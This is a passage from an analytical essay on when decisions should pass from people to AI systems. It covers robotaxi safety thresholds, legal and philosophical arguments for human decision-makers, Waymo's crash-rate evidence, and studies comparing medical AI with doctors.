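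The word "comparable" in the first constraint also matters, because a new robotaxi should be compared with a person driving an equally modern car. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers, in which the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking. The computer driver makes these cars more dangerous than they would be with a person driving, but their death rate is still lower than that of older cars without the braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. It may already have happened with driver-assistance features. They cite an estimate by Noah Goodall that early users of one such feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

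The limit on transferring risk between groups is the hardest constraint to define. Koopman and Widen list children, cyclists, road workers, people with darker skin and people with limited mobility among the groups it might protect. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report which recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, and that cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities. But if the groups are small enough, almost any change to traffic makes somebody worse off. A new bypass, for example, saves lives in the town but endangers the family whose farm it passes. Koopman avoids this problem by forbidding only a "substantive" increase in risk for an "identifiable" group, which leaves a regulator to decide what those words mean.

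The constraints don't remove the trade-offs that Koopman dislikes in a single score, either. If a slightly stricter limit on lawbreaking delays a car that would save 5,000 lives a year, whoever set the limit has in effect decided how much those lives are worth. More constraints also mean more ways to fail. A car with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of eight constraints has a 43% chance of meeting them all. The constraints may still be right, but each needs its own justification.

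### Designing for 100 to achieve 10

Koopman also thinks there is a case for a large margin over the human baseline. In a book extract on the blog Safe Autonomy, he compares this margin to the safety factor engineers use when they make a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. A factor of two is common where engineers understand the materials well. But nobody knows how to make software "twice as strong", and doubling the code may only double the number of mistakes.

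His reasoning starts with the safety that the cars should actually achieve. He suggests about ten times that of human drivers. This leaves room for variation in human crash rates, for drivers who overrate their own skill and expect a car to beat it, for news coverage that makes each robotaxi crash more damaging than an ordinary one, and for lawsuits that could affect a whole fleet. Then he allows for error in the prediction. Designers can't know before release how safe a car will be, and he thinks that mistakes and unexpected conditions could easily cost another factor of ten. So the team should aim for 100:

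achieved safety = intended safety / size of the error = 100 / 10 = 10

If designers underestimate a car's risk by a factor of ten, a car they expected to be ten times safer than a human driver would be only as safe as one, and a car they expected to be twice as safe would be five times as dangerous.

Some of these reasons, such as bad publicity and lawsuits, should carry little weight with a regulator because they are mainly the company's problem. But even someone who cares only about total deaths can have reason to want an allowance for error. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths, and a company expects its cars to cause 50. If there is a one in nine chance that the cars are ten times worse than expected, the expected number of deaths rises to 100 (8/9 × 50 + 1/9 × 500). If the company expects its cars to be four times safer than human drivers, the chance of a tenfold error would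 have to be one in three for expected deaths to reach 100. If it expects them to be ten times safer, the error would have to be certain.

So the size of the margin to demand depends mostly on how wrong the estimate could be. If engineers could show that their predictions were never off by more than a factor of two, this argument would support a margin of two.

A study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times safer than human drivers but would broadly accept only cars about 100 times safer.

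### The Families for Safe Streets rule

In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries in crashes, proposed a framework for regulating driverless cars called *Safety First, Always*. Its main proposal, the "Gain & Guard Rule", sets two conditions that a company's cars must meet before it can deploy them at full commercial scale. The Gain is that they must cut the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human drivers, averaged over all their authorised operating domains and weighted by how much they drive in each. The Guard is that they must not raise any of these rates in any single domain.

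Suppose a company's taxis operate in the three domains below, where people driving the same distance would have 1,000 crashes.

| Operating domain | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| City by day | 650 | 15 |
| City by night | 300 | 10 |
| Heavy rain | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 |

The taxis pass the Gain, since 95 is less than a tenth of 1,000. They fail the Guard because they are worse than people in heavy rain. The company could make them safer in the rain or take them off the road when it rains.

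The table also shows when the Guard makes a difference. A fleet that passes the Gain has at most a tenth as many crashes as people would. If it is worse than people in some domain, that domain must account for less than a tenth of the crashes that people would have had. So the Guard mainly protects people in small or unusual domains, and those are the places with the least data. (Miller supports the rule but doubts that anyone could measure deaths domain by domain, and would use injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations instead.)

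The Guard sorts crashes by place and conditions, so a car could pass it everywhere and still shift risk from passengers to pedestrians. The framework partly addresses this by requiring that certified cars detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device, as Changing Lanes reports. Another part, "The Lawful AV", lets regulators review, suspend and finally revoke a company's permission if its cars keep breaking traffic laws, even if nobody is hurt.

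Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that asking whether a driverless car is as safe as a human driver is like asking whether a new seat belt works as well as no seat belt. This is a fair criticism of requiring only equal safety, but a car that is twice as safe would halve the deaths. His better argument is that much greater safety is possible, since commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger-mile than driving, which he attributes to strict certification and independent investigation. He wants driverless cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers, with that minimum rising towards 100 times.

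Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026) lists Koopman and Miller among the contributors, so the framework is not entirely independent of the arguments above.

### What a high threshold costs

One objection to the tenfold target is that people will die while companies work towards it, as in RAND's scenarios for late introduction. Readers of Changing Lanes added that the number ten is arbitrary, and that no one would require a roundabout to be ten times safer than the dangerous junction it replaces. That is a good argument for roundabouts, which engineers understand well, but the case for a margin is stronger for driverless cars because a software update could cause the same failure in many cars at once.

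A high threshold also has diminishing returns. If driverless cars did all the driving in the United States, making them twice as safe as people would prevent 20,000 of the 40,000 yearly deaths. Making them four times as safe would prevent another 10,000, ten times another 6,000, and 100 times only 3,600 more. It is therefore hard to justify a long wait for the last improvements by the lives they would save directly, and a better reason to wait is that the estimate of how safe the cars are might be wrong.

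To limit the deaths caused by waiting, the framework certifies cars in five stages, from simulation to full commercial use, and regulators decide when a company may move on. According to Changing Lanes, cars that have not yet reached the tenfold standard could still be used in supervised pilot projects, at thresholds such as two and four times safer than people. These projects would save some lives in the meantime and give the company the experience it needs to improve.

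The strength of this reply depends on the size of the pilots. Suppose cars that are four times safer would drive 10% of American miles if the law allowed it, but pilots limit them to 1%. They prevent about 300 deaths a year instead of 3,000, so each year of waiting means about 2,700 more deaths. Once the cars are ten times safer and drive 10% of the miles, they prevent 3,600 deaths a year, which is 600 more than the earlier cars would have prevented. Even if the cars would never have improved without the rule, it would take four and a half years to make up for each year of waiting. Much larger pilots would greatly reduce this loss.

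The required margin rises from two to ten as regulators learn more about a car, even though uncertainty is greatest at the start. The lower early thresholds are defensible because fewer people are exposed. A hidden fault in 200 supervised cars can harm few people before someone notices it, while the same fault in a million cars could kill thousands.

The other common objection is that a high threshold protects whichever company is already ahead. Miller thinks Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, already meets the tenfold standard, although the 82% fall in injury crashes he cites is less than sixfold. If only one company could pass, no competitor would push it to lower fares or improve. The supervised stages are meant to give challengers a way into the market. But a company limited to pilots earns little and learns more slowly than a rival with a full fleet, so regulators would have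 to let the pilots grow large enough for a challenger to survive on them.

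## The case for leaving some decisions to people however accurate the machine

Some philosophers and lawyers think that for certain decisions, such as a prison sentence, being the most accurate judge does not give anyone the right to decide. No improvement in safety would answer this objection, though a company could answer all the earlier ones by making its system safe enough and spreading the remaining risk fairly.

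Courts already treat the authority to decide as separate from accuracy. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, seeks civil penalties (Yale Journal on Regulation). The Constitution gives jurors this authority even though they don't usually know more about securities fraud than the Commission's own judges.

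The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, imagines an AI that always reaches the same conclusions as human experts, and argues that giving it high-stakes decisions could still degrade people's dignity. Her assumption usefully takes accuracy out of the dispute, but it also means she never has to say how many extra mistakes are acceptable to keep a person deciding. In the headache example, keeping the doctors in charge means ten more missed bleeds per 1,000, so the arguments below have to show that people would lose something valuable enough to justify those misses if the AI decided instead.

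### Reasons and a hearing

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how Nevada's unemployment agency planned to have an AI tool recommend rulings on benefit claims. The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

Someone who loses her benefits needs to know why, so that she can dispute the decision and a court can check it. Lang (2021) warns in *Reviewing algorithmic decision making in administrative law* that AI may deprive some people of reasons that the law entitles them to. The Nevada tool would supply plenty of reasons, but they might not be the real ones, because a language model can write a persuasive case for either outcome. A referee who had not held the hearing herself could not check the explanation she was signing, because five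 minutes is too short to read the transcript of an hour's hearing.

This objection applies only to some systems. Anyone could tell a prisoner which of the 21 facts in Burgess's parole count went against him, whereas a psychiatrist's overall impression is harder to break down into specific reasons.

A hearing also brings in facts missing from the file. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because she missed an appointment while in hospital. Even a very accurate program will get her case wrong if the hospital's letter isn't in her file. But a program could request evidence and reassess her case, so this is mainly an argument for letting people add to the record. Citron (2008), writing about due process in automated government, thought that careful quality control could partly replace the older protections that automation makes ineffective.

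Susienka thinks the listener should be human for another reason. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term *recognition respect*, the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. A judge who sends someone to prison for life should understand what that means for that particular person and accept the weight of having decided it. She thinks an AI cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. In her view, an official who merely reads out the AI's conclusion does not do it either.

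She adds that people deserve a judgement about their own case rather than a report about people who resemble them. She overstates this point when she writes that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. A doctor's estimate of a patient's chances is also based on other patients, and most people would want to hear it.

The idea of recognition is more convincing, though its importance varies with the decision. Few people need an official to feel the moral weight of a decision about a parking fine. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones. Her examples include doctors as well as judges, but I think the case for requiring a human is weaker for doctors, at least in diagnosis.

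A patient with a bleed may well prefer the more accurate diagnosis, and a doctor can still explain it to her and take responsibility for her treatment.

### Someone to answer for the result

Nobody can sue a program, sack it or cross-examine it, so the usual remedy is to make a person approve each decision. Susienka doubts that this is enough, and quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warned of "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. A Nevada referee who spent five minutes on each ruling could sign 96 in an eight-hour day. She could be blamed for a mistake, but would have had little chance of preventing it.

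It seems fairer to blame the people who had real control. A hospital board that chose the headache program, monitors its miss rate and can switch it off has more influence over next year's missed bleeds than any single doctor. The law could require the board to name a director who answers for the results and to compensate patients harmed by negligence or by a defect in the program. This would address most of the worry about accountability without requiring a person to approve each case. It would not satisfy Susienka, who thinks a judge owes the defendant something even when the decision is correct. That claim is about recognition and needs the separate defence given above.

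### Authority to use public power

In a democracy, laws passed by elected representatives give officials the power to fine, imprison and deport people. If a parole board quietly lets a program decide who goes free, the program exercises a power that the legislature gave to the board. The program's accuracy doesn't make this legitimate, just as an excellent record doesn't entitle a retired judge to release prisoners.

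The legislature could, however, authorise the program, as it already gives power to expert agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI with these agencies. An agency usually understands its field better than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, but it may drift from its original purpose, for example by favouring the industry it regulates. American administrative law lets agencies use their expertise but keeps them within legal limits. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so knowing more does not entitle an agency to define its own powers.

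Caputo is mainly concerned with AI systems that help to govern other AI, but the same rules could apply to a program that decides benefit claims:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit before the agency decides a question of major importance. By analogy, a law could tell the program to apply listed conditions for benefits, but not simply to "promote welfare".
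- An agency must give its true reasons, and courts reject justifications that it invents afterwards. The program's explanation would have to match what actually produced the decision.
- Courts check whether the agency considered the whole record, even when they cannot judge whether its conclusion was right. The benefits office would have to keep the evidence that the program used.
- An agency must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. Claimants could then point out, for example, that appointment letters often arrive late in rural areas.

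True reasons are the hardest of these to secure. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to examine a model's internal workings, or monitor the reasoning it writes out, well enough to give people more assurance than they get from human agencies. Until such methods are reliable, a court may be unable to tell a true explanation from a plausible but false one. A legislature could therefore allow only simpler programs for decisions that require reasons.

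Unlike an agency, software can also change overnight. A company's update to a model can alter thousands of later decisions, so a legislature would have to decide which updates need a new round of public comment.

Administrative law therefore offers a way to delegate decisions as well as grounds for refusing to. Caputo stresses that relying on others' expertise is often sensible, but suggests that people may need to keep control of some matters, such as setting the thresholds for critical risks.

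Susienka worries that citizens would lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society, even if the program were backed by law. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. Some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery. A program that applied the Act perfectly would have returned everyone who had escaped. People have also abused their discretion, as when Southern juries acquitted white men who had murdered black people. Still, automating enforcement removes one obstacle to carrying out a terrible law.

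### When there is no correct answer

Nobody can show that a program decides better than people without correct answers to compare both sets of decisions with. A later scan can show whether a patient had a bleed, but no comparable test shows whether four years was the right sentence for a burglary.

Even predictions that time can confirm involve a choice of values. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. The company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much depends on what fairness means. An invented example shows why:

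| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| People who would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 40 | 16 |
| People wrongly rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk rating is correct 80% of the time in both groups, and the program misses a fifth of the reoffenders in both. Yet people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating. Better programming can't remove the conflict unless the predictions become perfect, because the figures are linked:

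share wrongly rated high risk = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who would reoffend, v is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, the share wrongly rated high risk must differ too.

Human judges face the same conflict, whether or not they notice it. Someone with authority has to choose which kind of equality matters most, but a program could then apply that choice. So this example is a stronger reason for people to set the goal than for them to decide each case.

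In *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, Elliott (2025) argues that discretion, ambiguity and a plurality of views are often necessary in public decisions. When a court decides which parent a child should live with, for example, people disagree about what makes a good childhood, and the judge works out what matters partly by hearing from the family. A formula would impose one answer on everyone. The outcome may already depend on which judge hears the case, which is a good reason for clearer guidelines and appeals, but it doesn't show that a program would choose better. The argument for using a system once it outperforms people doesn't apply in such cases, because nobody can establish that the system outperforms them.

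### What the law requires now

The best-known right to a human decision is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

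According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, decisions under these exceptions generally may not use sensitive data such as health records without explicit consent or a substantial public interest that the law recognises. An unconscious patient can't consent, so a European hospital would probably need a law that allowed the headache program to decide alone.

But the word "solely" leaves a large gap. Article 22 does not forbid a decision that a doctor makes after genuinely considering the program's output, even if she nearly always agrees with it. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review done after the decision.

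The European Commission has proposed allowing more decisions to be fully automated. In February 2026, *Datenschutz-Reform* described an early draft of the member states' position that would have removed this proposal. The member states have since agreed on a negotiating position on the wider package, but talks will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

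Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, including many that employers, courts and benefit offices use, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make each decision, but it normally requires two people to confirm a match when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face.

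These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In spring 2026, the Parliament and the member states both wanted these later dates (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026). The EU adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

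California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire workers, according to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). If they rely on it *primarily*, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that this happened. Employers can't use an output that the reviewer is unable to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the law too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

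The reviewer may use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because her output has fallen. A manager could confirm from the records that she packed fewer boxes without asking whether she was ill. The law also doesn't define "primarily", and the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. The law doesn't cover hiring or promotion, though a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

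Neither Article 22 nor the California law makes an exception for systems that are more accurate than people, but both let people give up some of the protection. Individuals can consent to an automated decision under Article 22, and a union can waive the California rules in a collective agreement (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). California is stricter about medicine. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. The headache program could therefore advise doctors there but not replace them.

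### A right to a better decision

Critics think these laws protect the wrong thing. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and rejected each one, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He proposed a right to better decisions instead, whether people or machines make them.

Suppose officials wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 valid benefit claims, while a program would wrongly refuse 40. Insisting on officials would then deny 20 more people money they are legally owed. Those people are wronged too, and a sympathetic official doesn't replace the money. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on human involvement most when the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and transport. Susienka could reply that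 recognition also matters most when the stakes are highest. That would explain why people might accept some loss of accuracy, but not how much they should accept.

Critics also doubt that human reasons deserve so much trust. An official may decide on instinct or prejudice and find a respectable justification later. Courts have a rule against after-the-fact justifications because agencies sometimes offer them. Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are. An auditor can rerun a claim through a program, changing only the claimant's name, to see whether the result changes. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge will remember the first hearing. The test lets people detect bias without relying on a language model's written explanation, though it doesn't make that explanation trustworthy.

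Finally, a person can hear an appeal after a program has decided. Suppose a program handles 10,000 claims and refuses 1,000 of them, 100 wrongly. If an official needs three hours for each claim, deciding all of them would take 30,000 hours, but giving every refused claimant a full hearing would take only 3,000. The office should probably offer these hearings automatically. If it waited for complaints and only 30 of the 100 wrongly refused claimants appealed, the other 70 would get nothing. It could also keep paying people who already receive benefits until their hearings were over.

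An appeal helps much less when the headache program sends home a patient with a bleed, because she may die before anyone reconsiders her case. To protect her, a doctor would have to check the scan before she left. That check helps only if doctors can catch the program's mistakes without overruling too many of its correct answers.

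## What comparisons between AI and people have found

Arguments about handing decisions to a better system matter only if such a system exists. The strongest evidence comes from driving, where one company's self-driving taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. In medicine, software has matched or beaten doctors at some tasks, but researchers tested much of it on written cases or alongside a doctor. On bail decisions, two careful studies reached opposite conclusions.

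### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had estimated 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, based on about 220 million miles. Waymo's own staff do this research, but they have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

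The two percentages rest on very different numbers of crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. A standard 95% confidence interval around a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Chance affects the percentage for crashes with any injury much less, because the counts are larger, at about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers.

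Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 19 times lower than the human rate, which meets the standard of a tenfold reduction that Families for Safe Streets proposed. Its rate for all injury crashes does not meet that standard.

Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it had many more cars on the road. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, more than 80% caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

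### Building a human benchmark

Nobody records every crash that people have, so Waymo estimates human drivers' crash rate. It counts police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out those on freeways, and divides by the miles people drove on the remaining roads. It then has to address several problems that could change the estimate.

Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers depend partly on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as bad if compared with their rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, which is the right choice. In 2022 Americans had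 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so the choice makes a large difference.

People also fail to report many crashes, while Waymo must report even small ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction is a national average and may be wrong for a particular city, but without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison probably favours people slightly.

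The hardest adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5.2, the rate people would have if they drove the same mix of streets. Waymo reweights the human figures this way. People also crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

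The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful ones, though Waymo does use a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger in some of its simulations. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's cars would have about 64% fewer than careful drivers. Waymo would probably pass a test based on careful drivers too, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure suggests.

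There is little evidence on how AI compares with professional drivers, who are a harder test. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. People driving for Uber had 15.5 crashes per million miles and driverless Waymos had 14.1. Waymo had driven slightly under a million miles and had only about 14 crashes, so the difference is very weak evidence that Waymo was safer.

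### Insurance claims and the insurers' institute

Insurance claims offer another way to compare drivers, besides police records. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, studied liability claims, which people make when they think someone else should pay for a crash. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million driverless miles. The researchers used more than 500,000 claims against human drivers to estimate that people would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower.

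Claims roughly indicate who was at fault, whereas Waymo's other figures include every crash its cars were in. The study also compared the taxis with cars built between 2018 and 2021, many of which can brake automatically in an emergency. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from newer cars. This addresses much of Koopman and Widen's worry about a "risk subsidy". But Waymo had only two injury claims, and both were still open when it announced the result.

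The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four places. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

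To get the second figure, the researchers had to decide which of the companies' crashes an ordinary person would have reported. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged the rest from written descriptions. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and then drove away. Of 736 crashes reported by several companies, they kept 22%, including 64 involving driverless Waymos.

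Someone else might have sorted these crashes differently. But a 68% reduction means that people would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. For the cars to be no better than people, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes, which seems very unlikely.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of people's police-reported crashes happen there. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including freeway driving in the human figures would tend to make people look better. The study gives no evidence about how the cars would do on freeways.

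Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the institute's results confirm its own study of 56.7 million miles, which found 79% fewer injury crashes. The overall figures agree well, but the table shows less agreement for individual cities. The middle column gives the institute's results, and the last column gives Waymo's latest.

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes, to June 2026 |
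|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The two columns cover different crashes in different years, and Waymo had only just started in Austin in 2024, so the institute had very little data there. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo estimates that people there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, and a lower estimate would make the reduction smaller. Waymo's cars seem to be safer than the average driver in San Francisco on either measure, but how much safer depends on the method.

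### What the critics dispute

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the transport writer David Zipper (January 2026) interviewed several researchers who were not convinced that robotaxis are safer. Zipper reports Koopman's point that Waymo's cars drive about half their California mileage without passengers. An ordinary taxi always has a driver and has a passenger about half the time, so it carries 1.5 people on average, compared with 0.5 for a robotaxi. If both crashed equally often, the robotaxi would injure about a third as many of its own occupants.

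Waymo's cars have fewer people inside to be hurt, which is a real benefit but makes the injury figures a poor measure of how well the cars drive. It can't explain most of the gap with human drivers, though. Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, whose risk doesn't depend on how many people are in the car.

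Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The benchmark excludes freeways, which partly answers this objection. Liu also doubts that it makes sense to add up miles from different versions of the software, and Koopman thinks companies should restart the count after every major update.

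Waymo could gather new evidence about ordinary injuries fairly quickly after an update, because its fleet now drives about 50 million miles every three months. In the first 20 million miles, human drivers would have had about 75 injury crashes over the same distance, which is enough to notice if the new version had become much worse. They would have had only about four serious crashes, so a problem that caused rare but terrible ones could easily go unnoticed.

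Average crash rates can also miss a fault that every car shares. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one while a pupil was crossing. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The violations don't contradict the injury figures.

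Another complication is that staff in remote centres advise a Waymo when it cannot determine how to proceed. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that no safety claim is complete without details of this "human babysitting". The crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. It still shows a city how many people the service injures today, but it is a less reliable guide if the company expands faster than its remote staff, or if every car needs help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped where they were and blocked major junctions.

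Zipper concluded that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than one with a human driver. The institute's study makes that hard to maintain for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. The conclusion still holds for deaths, because Waymo and its critics agree that its cars haven't driven far enough for deaths to be compared separately.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* points out that other companies still don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't work out a crash rate. Where a comparison was possible, Chen and Shladover's figures show that Cruise's driverless cars had about 60 crashes per million miles, four times as many as Waymo's in the same city. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise car, which then dragged her 20 feet to the kerb. General Motors closed Cruise the following year.

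### Medicine: written cases and real patients

Many studies compare doctors with language models by giving both a written description of a patient and checking their diagnoses against a known answer. Takita and colleagues (2025) combined 83 studies of generative AI, many of this kind, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*. The models were right 52% of the time, which was about as often as doctors who weren't specialists in the subject and about 16 percentage points less often than specialists.

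Takita and colleagues judged most of the studies to have a high risk of bias, partly because nobody could rule out that the test cases were in a model's training data. The latest studies also date from mid-2024, and models have improved a lot since then. The studies' average result is therefore a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do.

Brodeur and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by giving o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, the messy records of fewer than 80 real patients who had come to a Boston emergency department. Using only what was known when the patients arrived, the model found the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced doctors. But nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask and what to write down, and nobody acted on the model's answers.

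An AI's accuracy on a prepared case description can greatly overstate how well people do with its help. In a randomised study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the British public a description of a medical problem and asked them to work out what was wrong. The language models, given the full description, named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models for help did so about a third of the time, no better than people who looked things up however they liked. Some of those using the models left out important symptoms, and others didn't follow good advice. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

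Breast screening has much better evidence because researchers have followed real patients. MASAI, a Swedish trial with public and charitable funding, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two screening methods. In the usual method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software rated the risk of each mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those rated riskiest. The method using software required 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method.

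Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, according to results published in *The Lancet* in early 2026. This showed that screening with the software was no worse by this measure, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial is good evidence for screening with AI help, but not for letting the software decide alone, because a radiologist still read every image.

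A few medical systems decide alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and needs no doctor to interpret them. Its maker funded a trial of 900 patients at primary-care clinics. The system detected 87% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set beforehand.

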